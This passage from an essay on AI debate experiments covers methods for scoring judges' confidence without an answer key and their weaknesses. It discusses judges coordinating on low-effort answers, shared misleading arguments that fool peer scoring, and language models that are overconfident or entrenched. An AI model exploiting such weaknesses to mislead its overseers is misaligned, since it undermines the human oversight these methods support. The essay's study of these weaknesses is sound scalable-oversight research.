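Nora doesn't have to do this arithmetic. She only has to trust the experimenter to turn her report into the forecast she would have made herself. To do this, the experimenter has to know the three percentages in the example, perhaps from earlier debates on resolvable questions, and the judges have to accept them. Miller and colleagues also assume that judges' impressions are independent once the truth is fixed. If the claim is false, for example, one judge being convinced doesn't make another more likely to be convinced. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no judge can gain by misreporting if the others report honestly.

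Researchers running debate experiments usually want judges to give a probability rather than a yes or no. Miller and colleagues prove that peer prediction can collect a rough probability when there are only two possible truths, provided that a stronger impression is always stronger evidence for the same answer. Judges choose from confidence bands of equal width, such as 60% to 80%. The experimenter treats each band as a belief at its midpoint, works out how likely a peer would then be to choose each band, and grades this forecast with a version of the Brier score. A judge does best by choosing the band that contains her belief.

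However, judges have only a weak incentive to read the debate. In the example, a judge who skips it and says "convinced" has an expected score of −0.95, while one who reads it and reports honestly averages −0.91. An experimenter can scale the payments by any amount, but would have to pay about $36 per point to cover the $1.25 that a round of reading cost Nora in an earlier example. If she could report a probability and be scored against the truth, the same impression of the debate would raise her expected score by 0.13, almost four times as much.

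### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the experimenter to know how judges' impressions depend on the truth. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, removes this requirement by having each judge answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the judges will choose each answer.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia. Say that 40% of the judges answer "no", and that the predicted share for "no" was 25%. (The method averages the logarithms of the judges' predictions, but we can suppose here that they all predicted 25%.) Each judge who answered "no" gets an *information score* of

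log₂(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.68

The other 60% answered "yes", for which the prediction was 75%, so they each get log₂(0.60/0.75), or about −0.32. The minority earns more because its answer was *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the judges had predicted. Each judge also gets a *prediction score*, which is the sum over the answers of

actual share × log₂(her prediction / actual share)

This is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise, so it gives her a reason to predict honestly.

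Rewarding surprisingly common answers makes judges honest because a judge's own opinion is evidence about other people's. A judge who finds an argument convincing has learned that it convinces at least one person, so she should expect it to convince more people than an unconvinced judge would expect. She therefore expects the group's average prediction for her own answer to be too low, and her honest answer is the one she expects to be surprisingly common.

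In the debate example, convinced judges predict that 71% will be convinced, and unconvinced judges predict 54%. In a large group, the information scores are as follows.

| Answer | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Convinced" | 85% against a predicted 68%: +0.32 | 45% against a predicted 61%: −0.44 |
| "Not convinced" | 15% against a predicted 31%: −1.05 | 55% against a predicted 37%: +0.55 |

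An unconvinced judge thinks the claim has a 21% chance of being true. She expects 0.21 if she says so and −0.27 if she claims to be convinced.

The method needs a large group of judges who started with the same beliefs, and judges with the same opinion have to make the same predictions. The experimenter doesn't need to know those starting beliefs. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected information score. The equilibrium in which all the judges swap "yes" and "no" has the same expected information score as honesty.

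### Estimating error rates from agreement

The previous section used surrogate scoring rules to correct a judge's score for a panel's known error rates. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) replace the panel with one randomly chosen judge and estimate the error rates from how often judges agree across many claims.

Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and judges say "yes" to 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. An experimenter who doesn't know these last two figures can still observe that

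- one judge says "yes" to 60% of the claims
- two judges both say "yes" to 42% of them
- three judges all say "yes" to 31.8% of them

If judges' errors are independent, only one pair of error rates fits all of these observations. Judges who said "yes" to 40% of true claims and 90% of false ones would also produce the 60% and the 42%, but three of them would all say "yes" 33% of the time. After finding the error rates, the experimenter applies the surrogate rule as before. If the reference judge reported a probability, the experimenter turns it into a verdict by random draw, so a report of 80% counts as "yes" 80% of the time.

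The experimenter needs to know whether more than half of the claims are true, but not that the exact share is 60%. Without knowing which side of half the share falls on, nobody could distinguish these judges from a group that is usually wrong about a set in which only 40% of the claims are true. The method fails if exactly half are true.

With enough judges and claims, this method makes honesty a judge's best policy even if the others lie, provided every judge uses the same strategy for all her claims. If the others say "yes" to everything, the method treats their reports as uninformative and pays her nothing whatever she says. Liu and Chen prove that no method can make honesty strictly best in this sense when judges can use a different strategy for each claim.

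They tested the method on seven sets of human judgments with known answers. In one, 20 people answered 90 questions about the prices of artworks. The participants were wrong 61% of the time on one of the two classes of artwork, and the method estimated 57% without seeing the answers. Across the seven sets, the mean squared error in participants' estimated Brier scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.02, so a typical estimate was off by 0.04 to 0.14. An error of 0.14 is larger than the 0.10 difference between debate and consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment. The method also gave scores close to the true Brier scores in a forecasting competition with over 1,000 participants and more than 100 political events.

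In all seven sets, the estimated error rates were no higher than the true ones, and some were much lower. For people identifying skin lesions, the true rates were 29% and 43%, and the estimates were 13% and 29%. We would expect this if people tended to make the same mistakes, because the method treats agreement as accuracy. In the extreme case, if 60% of claims are true and all the judges always agree, saying "yes" 60% of the time, the method will estimate that they never make mistakes, even if they are wrong about most of the claims.

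### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues use a simpler method that relies on choosing good judges. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups, and ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Her payment falls with the squared distance between her prediction and that median. If she expects the other group to be careful and accurate, her best estimate of their median should be her best estimate of the truth.

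They illustrate how this could fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The forecasters could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when their answers match, all three outcomes are equilibria. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect that such work would lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is stable. A reputation for careful work therefore helps rule out the low-effort answers, which the scoring rule can't do alone.

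The method also distorts reports when judges have different evidence. In the running example, a convinced judge believes that the claim is 65.4% likely to be true, and an unconvinced judge believes that it is 21.4% likely. If a convinced judge has to predict another judge's belief, her expectation is

0.71 × 65.4% + 0.29 × 21.4% ≈ 53%

and an unconvinced judge's is 45%. A difference of 44 points between their beliefs becomes a difference of 8 points between their reports. If each judge is predicting the others' reports, which are also predictions, the reports move even closer to the 50% where everybody started. Karger and colleagues cite a result by Waggoner and Chen that explains this pull. In equilibrium, payment for matching another person's answer elicits what the two of them know in common.

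Their remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, so a forecaster who has read the article should use it. Judges in a debate experiment could likewise discuss the transcript within their groups, but one persuasive member might spread a mistake as easily as a correction.

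Tetlock recommends reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk, including how much a proposed policy would reduce it and how insightful an explanation is. Both questions resemble what a debate judge has to assess.

### Experiments with people

Researchers can test whether these methods make people honest by asking questions with known answers. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names, scientific terms and similar items they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. Participants who received these payments without any explanation also became less likely to claim to recognize invented items as the survey went on.

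*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the truth serum where researchers couldn't tell whether any particular person was lying but knew how an honest group's answers should be distributed. If people roll dice in private, for example, about one in six should report a six. The truth serum brought the answers closer to the honest distribution.

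Both experiments are good tests of whether the truth serum discourages lying, but their participants could easily work out the honest answer, such as whether they recognized a brand. A debate judge has to read and think before she has an honest answer to give, and neither experiment shows that the truth serum would make her read more carefully.

Peer prediction did badly in an online experiment that Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams published in 2014. Participants played a repeated game in groups, and a peer-prediction rule determined their payments. Liu and Chen cite it as evidence that people reach dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. Most players in a comparison condition without peer prediction were consistently honest, so the peer-prediction payments made people less honest. Playing repeatedly with the same people probably made coordination easier than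 it would be for judges who never meet. But debate judges have an additional reason to coordinate, because it lets them skip the reading, whereas honesty in the game took no effort.

Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on ten resolvable questions. Online participants forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. In the ordinary scoring group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal scoring group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament. In the control group, they went to people drawn at random. The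 table shows the median error in each group, relative to the control group's average error.

| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error over the whole range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

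The first two groups did equally well on the main measure (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group. On the measure that covered each person's whole range of forecasts, which is closer to a test of confidence, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.03).

The result is encouraging, but the participants were predicting the forecasts of experts who had been offered a prize for predicting the real outcomes. The study therefore tested scoring against a proxy verdict. It didn't test whether two groups would remain accurate if each were paid only for predicting the other.

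The researchers did set up two such groups in another study, each with a dozen strong forecasters. The groups predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But the groups were paid to converge, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

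### Coordination and different starting beliefs

Judges can raise their scores under peer prediction by coordinating. In the running example, each judge scores −0.49 if they all always say "convinced", compared with an average of −0.91 if they all read the debate and report honestly. Always saying "convinced" is also an equilibrium, because a judge who expects the others to say it does best to say it too.

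Miller and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns and picking each reference judge at random after the reports are in, which makes private deals harder. They also show how to subtract another judge's score from each payment so that the payments add up to zero and the group can't make more money by coordinating. However, judges who all say "convinced" without reading still save themselves the work. Under the truth serum, if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the information score is log₂(1/1) = 0, while honest judges in the example average 0.11. Honesty therefore pays the group better as long as the prediction score is weighted less than the information score.

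Judges may be able to coordinate without communicating. Gao and colleagues show that if people can coordinate on some signal that takes little effort to observe, peer prediction always has equilibria in which no one evaluates the items carefully. In a debate, judges might all favour the side with more quotations, or the one that spoke last. Copies of one AI model could share such a habit without any intention to coordinate. Gao and colleagues also find that checking some reports against a trusted evaluator gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction methods, while needing less access to the truth. An experimenter who can check a random share of the questions should therefore probably do that instead of using peer scoring, which is mainly of interest for questions that no one can check.

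Judges may also start with different beliefs. Suppose Nora thought before the debate that the claim was 80% likely to be true, but the experimenter's calculations assume 50%. The debate doesn't convince her, but because of her starting belief, she still thinks there is a 66% chance that another judge was convinced. The experimenter will treat "not convinced" as a forecast of 54% and "convinced" as a forecast of 71%. Her 66% is closer to 71%, so her expected score is higher if she lies (about −0.94 against −0.97).

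Miller and colleagues reply that the experimenter can ask for her starting belief and use it in the calculation, preferably before she sees the product (here, the debate). Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment nearly always began close to 50%, so it is reasonable to assume a common starting belief for invented stories. That assumption is poor for contested subjects, because judges may disagree before the debate. The COVID-19 experiment deliberately recruited judges with opposing views, and judges of moral questions would probably also start out disagreeing.

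### When honest judges are wrong

Like any scoring rule, peer scoring can get judges to report their beliefs honestly even when those beliefs are wrong. This hardly matters for restaurant reviews, because readers want to know whether people like the food. It matters for debate because the purpose is to find out whether an answer is correct.

Peer scoring doesn't simply reward the majority. In the Philadelphia example, the truth serum pays the better-informed minority more. Liu and Chen's method detected that people were wrong more often than right about one class of artworks, without using any of the prices. Both methods can therefore detect some mistakes that a majority vote would miss.

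Methods that score judges against one another depend on a difference between judges who are right and judges who are wrong. People who think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia don't anticipate how many will disagree, and people who misjudge the prices of paintings don't all misjudge the same paintings. If all the judges make the same mistake and expect one another to make it, their reports will look just like those of judges who are all correct.

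### The same transcript for every judge

Debate makes such shared mistakes likely. When an experiment has several judges per question, they typically all read the same transcript, so a misleading argument can mislead them all. They then agree because the argument is persuasive, but peer scoring treats their agreement as a sign that they are right.

In a modified version of the running example, half of the debates about false claims contain a misleading quotation, and these debates convince 80% of judges. The other half convince only 10%. True claims still convince 85% of judges, and the average for false claims is still 45%, so an experimenter who looks at one judge at a time will see no change. Nora reads a debate with the misleading quotation and notices that the quotation omits a crucial line. She is now almost certain that the claim is false, but she expects 80% of the other judges to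 be convinced. Under peer prediction, she expects −0.94 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she says the debate convinced her. As with the panel that read the same debate, the payment gives her a reason to hide the flaw.

Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a review panel, where an economist may have her own opinion of a proposal and also a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of it. They compare her to a yes-man, who tells his boss what he expects the boss to believe, and concede that no way of scoring a single report can remove the temptation to do this. They recommend asking for more reports, until nothing else the judge knows would help to predict the reference judge's report. Nora could say separately that she is unconvinced, that a quotation is misleading, and that most judges will miss it. The experimenter would then need to know how often judges who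 say this are right about their peers.

Under the truth serum, Nora already has to predict the others' answers, and whether she is rewarded depends on what the misled judges predict. Suppose 20% of the judges notice the missing line and correctly predict that 20% will be unconvinced. If the other 80% find the quotation so decisive that they expect only 5% to be unconvinced, "not convinced" is more common than predicted and scores about +1.60. If they expect 29%, as in the original example, it scores −0.42, and Nora would have done better to say that she was convinced. So the truth serum rewards judges who see through an argument only if the misled judges overestimate how many others will agree with them. A skilled debater could prevent that overestimate by acknowledging that some readers will have doubts.

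Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness in a purer form. It rewards judges for the knowledge they share, which in a debate comes mostly from the transcript.

### Separate debates and separate judges

An experimenter could run several debates on each question, show each judge only one transcript, and score her against judges who read a different one. Suppose the misleading quotation appears independently in half of the debates about the same false claim. After noticing the missing line, Nora expects only 45% of the judges of another debate to be convinced. An honest report now has an expected score of −1.01, and a false one −1.21. Lying therefore lowers her expected score by 0.19, whereas it raised it by 0.19 when the judges shared a transcript.

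The benefit disappears if the same quotation turns up in every debate. With these figures, Nora does better by being honest as long as she thinks the chance that the other debate contains it is below about 75%. It is doubtful that real debates would vary this much. Picking the most persuasive of many candidate arguments, as Khan and colleagues did, would tend to select the same strong quotation each time. Using different AI models as debaters, or forbidding debaters in the second debate from using the first debate's main quotation, would make the transcripts more independent. But if the source material is misleading, honest debaters in every debate may repeat the same mistake.

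Separate debates also make a judge's pay depend more on luck. She may find her transcript unconvincing because her debaters were poor, which doesn't affect the debate another judge reads. The judges' reports will then be less closely related, so careful reading will earn her less. The experimenter has to pay for more debates as well as more judges.

Using separate groups of judges is a much weaker remedy when they all read the same transcript. Karger and colleagues keep their groups apart and their membership anonymous so that friends can't agree on answers in advance. That makes coordination harder, but both groups still read the same misleading quotation. Groups with different backgrounds would help if they tended to miss different things. For example, engineers might notice a false claim about drainage that lawyers would accept. But the lawyers would then have reason to predict what the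 engineers think. Miller and colleagues also note that the experimenter has to model each type of judge separately when their impressions systematically differ.

AI judges raise the same difficulty, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes even when they read different debates. Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models, using a small model as the evaluator. When the evaluated models were much more capable than the evaluator, peer-prediction scores predicted their honesty better than the evaluator's direct ratings did. This is promising for scalable oversight, but the test measured the honesty of models' answers, not the accuracy of judges who have all heard the same persuasive argument.

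Experimenters could test that on questions with an answer key. They would run two or more debates per question and calculate each judge's peer score twice, once against judges who read the same transcript and once against judges who read a different one. They could then compare both scores with the judge's Brier score. If shared arguments are a serious problem, the scores from separate transcripts should identify the accurate judges better, especially on questions where a false answer won the first debate.

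## What can confidence still show on questions with no answer key?

Random checks and peer scoring are meant to make judges report honestly. But even if Nora honestly reports 90% confidence on a question with no answer key, the experimenter still has to decide how much to rely on her report. It may help to look at her record on other questions and to check whether her reports are consistent with one another.

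### Applying a judge's record to other questions

Suppose Nora judges some questions with an answer key and others about strategy or values. On the questions with a key, she gives 40 verdicts at 90% confidence, and 30 of them are right. The experimenter therefore reads her 90% as 75% on the other questions, and corrects her other levels of confidence in the same way. If she reports 90% confidence that a different drainage plan would have prevented a flood, the experimenter records 75%.

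The 75% comes from only 40 verdicts, so Nora's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. More verdicts would narrow that range, but the method would still assume that her confidence relates to correctness in the same way on both sets of questions. Three quarters of the verdicts she gives at 90% confidence have to be right on each set. Her overall accuracy can differ between the sets. If the strategy questions are harder, she can give fewer verdicts at 90% and more at 60%, and the correction will still work.

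That could easily be false. As with random checking, Nora can often tell which questions have a key, and she may report more carefully on those. On some views of morality, there is also no fact about how many of her moral verdicts are right, so there is nothing for the correction to estimate.

### Evidence on whether calibration transfers

The little direct evidence we have about human judges isn't encouraging. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were overconfident, so a correction fitted to them would lower reported confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges answered questions about the same stories, but their reported confidence needed raising. If calibration can change that much while the type of question stays the same, it is hard to trust a correction fitted on questions about stories and applied to questions of strategy.

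Calibration can also depend on how hard the questions are. When Radharapu and colleagues tested AI judges, the calibration error of Llama 70B's stated confidence was about three times as large on a harder benchmark as on an easy one. A correction fitted on the easy benchmark would have left most of the error on the harder one.

Discrimination, the tendency to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, may transfer to these questions better than calibration does. The model that Damani and colleagues trained kept nearly all of its discrimination on unfamiliar datasets, but not its calibration. If judges are similar, an experimenter could still use their confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck first, without claiming to know how many are wrong.

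An experimenter can test a correction by leaving out one topic at a time, for example by fitting it on law and medicine and trying it on translation. If the correction fails, experimenters shouldn't use it on questions of value. It might still fail on those questions after passing the test, because topics with answer keys may resemble one another more than they resemble topics without them.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

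A judge's confidence also depends on what she believes about the AI she is judging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI system's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the larger of the two experiments, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned $15 for each correct verdict. That bonus gave them a reason to look for GPT-4's mistakes, but not to choose their exact probabilities carefully.

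Participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so their confidence contained some information. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than GPT-4's. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%.

These results suggest that a correction can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a judge nearly always adopts the AI system's answer and reports 90% confidence. If the system is right on 75% of the questions with a key, the experimenter will read her 90% as 75%. If it is right on only half of the strategy questions, the correct figure there is 50%, but her reports look the same.

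The smaller experiment shows that even a comparison between two methods may not transfer. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model whose initial answer was right on three of them. The average probability they gave to that answer rose from 53% to 81%. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer and was more accurate when the model was wrong, but its Brier scores were worse by about 0.05. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group scored better because it trusted the model more and the model was usually right. They warn that the difference may not appear where the model isn't usually right.

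A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one judge always reports 80% for the AI system's answer and a more sceptical one always reports 65%.

| Share of the AI system's answers that are right | Brier score of the trusting judge | Brier score of the sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The trusting judge does slightly better on the first set and much worse on the second. An experimenter with an answer key for only the first set would choose the method that produced the trusting judge.

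Hiding the AI system's own answer from the judge, as debates with assigned sides do, removes some of this influence, but the judge may be able to guess the answer. In an example from Recchia and colleagues, the judge has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals, and already knows that the model will claim this.

### Opposite answers and swapped speeches

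The second strategy looks for contradictions among a judge's reports. Suppose a judge gives a 60% chance to "the plan would have prevented the flood" and, in a separate session, a 60% chance to "the plan would not have prevented the flood". Someone could sell her a 60-cent ticket on each claim, with each ticket paying $1 if its claim is true. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, whatever the truth about the flood. The experimenter can therefore tell that at least one of her reports is wrong without knowing which.

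A response form that makes a judge divide 100% between two answers can hide this fault, because the two reports will always add up to 100%. To detect it, the experimenter has to ask about each answer separately. This works best with AI judges, because a person will probably remember her first report when she gives the second.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this with forecasts of future events. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives probabilities a and b to opposite events, the measure is

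−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is zero when the two reported probabilities, a and b, add up to 100%. Reports of 50% and 60% give 0.01, while reports of 89% and 1% give nearly 0.06, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, scored 0.01 or higher on 58% of the pairs built from questions on forecasting websites.

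Correcting such a fault guarantees only a small improvement in score, though. Suppose a judge's probabilities for two opposite answers add up to 1 + e. Subtracting e/2 from each improves her average Brier score on the two questions by e²/4, whichever answer is right. For the judge who reported 60% twice, removing the 20-point contradiction improves the score only from 0.26 to 0.25, and her corrected reports of 50% each do not help anyone decide about the flood.

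Consistency is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared several models and found that inconsistency between forecasts of opposite events had a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. The correlations were higher, at 0.92 and 0.71, for a check that compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. But the researchers tested few models, and better models may simply do well on both consistency and accuracy. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts passed the targeted checks more often but did not become reliably more accurate.

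A judge's confidence also shouldn't depend on which debater's speech comes first on the page. Suppose an AI judge gives answer A 80% when the speech for A is on top and 60% when it is underneath. The experimenter can average the two to get 70%, but the 20-point gap is still a fault in the judge. This test requires speeches that the debaters wrote simultaneously, because a debater who speaks second may be replying to the first, which makes the order part of the argument. The experimenter should also run the same version twice to see how much the judge's reported confidence varies when nothing has changed.

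### Changes of mind

A judge can't expect the next round to raise her confidence, so her changes of mind should show no pattern predictable from her earlier reports. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this principle into a test that uses only the sequence of reports.

They define two quantities for a judge whose probability for a claim is p.

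- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in p from one report to the next.
- *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. The reduction in uncertainty is its starting value minus its final value.

For a judge who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. To see why, take a single change from p to p′. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

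If the judge can't predict the direction of the change, p′ equals p on average, so the right side averages zero. The same holds for every later change. The equality doesn't depend on what evidence the person receives, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) emphasizes, so an experimenter can apply the test without knowing whether the debaters argued well or honestly.

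Suppose Nora's reports go 50%, 90%, 50%. Her movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen. This can happen to a careful judge who finds a decisive quotation and then learns that it was misleading, but it shouldn't happen often. If her 90% reports reflect what she believes, and every debate that reaches 90% ends at either 50% or 100%, only one in five should fall back to 50%. Movement and uncertainty reduction then both average 0.20. If half of them fall back, movement averages about 0.25 and uncertainty reduction only 0.13, so Nora changes her mind about twice as much as her reduction in uncertainty warrants.

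The judge in the debate about the spy Pashkov reported 50%, 30%, 60% and 99%. Her movement was 0.28 and her uncertainty fell by 0.24. A single debate is too little data to interpret the difference. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across all the sequences is at least 3, which would take about eleven debates like this one.

They applied the measure to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so the measure seems to capture a lasting trait. In their model, overreaction to new evidence produces too much movement for the certainty gained, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias produce too little.

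A change that starts from p = 50% always passes the test, because the term 2p − 1 is then zero. A judge who began every debate at 50% and moved to 75% for whichever answer came first would show no excess movement. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues nearly always started close to 50%, so the test could show almost nothing about how they responded to the opening statements.

Random variation in the reports also counts as movement. If Nora's reports vary around her belief with a standard deviation of five points, this variation adds 0.005 to the average difference at each step. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random swings may be a fault worth detecting if they occur in the beliefs themselves.

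### The same principle applied to language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models with a related measure (a *martingale* is a sequence whose next change is zero on average, whatever came before). They measured how strongly a model's change of mind depends on where it started, by fitting

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M should be zero. A positive M means that models with high starting beliefs tend to move up relative to models with low ones, which the researchers call entrenchment. They tested six models on forecasting questions, decisions about whether to accept conference papers, and value-laden claims from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds.

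When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for the value-laden claims. An M of 0.10 means that a model that starts at 80% moves up by about four points more per step than one that starts at 40%. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the overall average of M.

The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves. For forecasting questions, no value of M differed significantly from zero. For value-laden claims, 17 of 18 values of M were positive, averaging about 0.07, but only four were significant. Debate may have reduced entrenchment a little on the value-laden claims, but this isn't strong evidence that it did.

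He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each step of the models' reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, rather than asking the models for their confidence. On a small sample, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people. Errors in the ratings probably didn't create the positive values of M, because when GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high by chance, its next rating will tend to be lower, which lowers M. On forecasting questions, higher M went with worse Brier scores. Nobody can check whether the same is true for questions of value, where the entrenchment was worse.

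*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies M and the Augenblick–Rabin statistic to language models and accounts for noise in the reported beliefs.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found overconfidence without knowing the result of any debate. It studied the debaters' confidence rather than a judge's. Ten language models debated six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the model reported how likely it was to win, from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between different models and 60 in each of three set-ups where a model faced a copy of itself. The table shows average confidence.

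| Set-up | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical models, each told its chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Identical models, reports visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Calibrated debaters must average 50% confidence that they will win, whether they are identical or differ in skill, because every debate has one winner and one loser. If one side of the motion is easier to defend, the debater on that side should report more than 50% and the other should report less by the same amount. In debates between different models, the final average was 83.3%, which is 33 points too high. Confidence also rose steadily, which is a second fault because it makes the debaters' changes of mind predictable.

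In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both might have had some reason for optimism in a particular debate. But such private information can't raise average confidence across all debates, so the averages are better evidence of overconfidence.

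An average can also be right by accident. The models that were told their chance was 50% averaged exactly 50.0% after their opening speeches, but the averages for individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. In another variant, the researchers told models to consider why their opponent might win, and confidence rose only three points during the debate, from 67% to 70%. That removed most of the drift, but the debaters were still 20 points overconfident.

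The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. A debater's confidence that it will win also differs from a judge's confidence in an answer. But an experimenter could apply the same reasoning to AI judges by asking about a set of claims and, separately, about the negation of each. Half of the full set must be true, so a calibrated judge's probabilities must average 50%. This wouldn't show which claims were true. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish which debater had won either, because their six AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

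### A judge who is consistent and always wrong

A judge can pass all of these tests and still be wrong every time. Suppose Olga starts every debate 50% confident in the claim. Halfway through, she reports 80% or 20%, and the side she favours is right four times in five. By the end she is certain and always right. Her movement and her uncertainty reduction both average 0.25.

Tess hears the same debates but reads every sign of truth as a sign of falsehood. She reports 20% when Olga reports 80%, and 0% when Olga reports 100%. Her probabilities for opposite answers add up to one, and the order of the speeches doesn't affect her. Her changes are the same size as Olga's but in the opposite direction, so they are just as unpredictable. Her movement and uncertainty reduction also average 0.25. All her final verdicts are wrong, but detecting this requires an answer key, though only for a single question.

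Tess is an extreme case, but milder versions are common on questions of value. One judge may think that promises nearly always outweigh the distress of keeping them, while another thinks the opposite. Both can apply their views without contradiction. If there is a right answer, at least one of them is badly wrong, and consistency tests can't show which.

Inconsistency proves that a judge has made a mistake somewhere, but she can be consistent and still be inaccurate. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test will not reject someone who misunderstands the evidence but updates correctly on that misunderstanding. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of their checks, and that a model trained to be consistent might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

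Consistency tests may also find fewer faults as AI judges improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among models not yet trained to follow instructions, larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. A very capable judge could give coherent probabilities and still share a mistaken assumption with the debaters.

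### What an experimenter can still measure

Without an answer key, confidence still shows how far judges disagree. If ten judges all report 50%, the debate probably settled nothing. If five report 95% and five report 5%, the average is the same, but the debate convinced people in opposite directions. The experimenter can then ask each group of judges which argument convinced them. On a factual question, their answers may reveal that half the judges misread a quotation. On a moral question, the judges may agree about every argument but weigh the values differently, so another round of debate may not bring them closer to agreement.

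Judges show hesitation when they report confidence near 50%, reverse their judgments or ask for more rounds. An experimenter can use these signs to choose questions for a second debate or a more expert judge. Selecting questions this way will miss confident mistakes, such as those made by participants in Recchia and colleagues' study who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

Confidence also measures how judges respond to an argument. An experimenter can remove one speech from the transcript for a randomly chosen half of the judges. If judges who read the speech report 70% confidence on average and the others report 55%, the speech raised confidence by about 15 points. This difference is a sound measure of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the argument was correct, because a misleading quotation could raise confidence as much as a valid proof.

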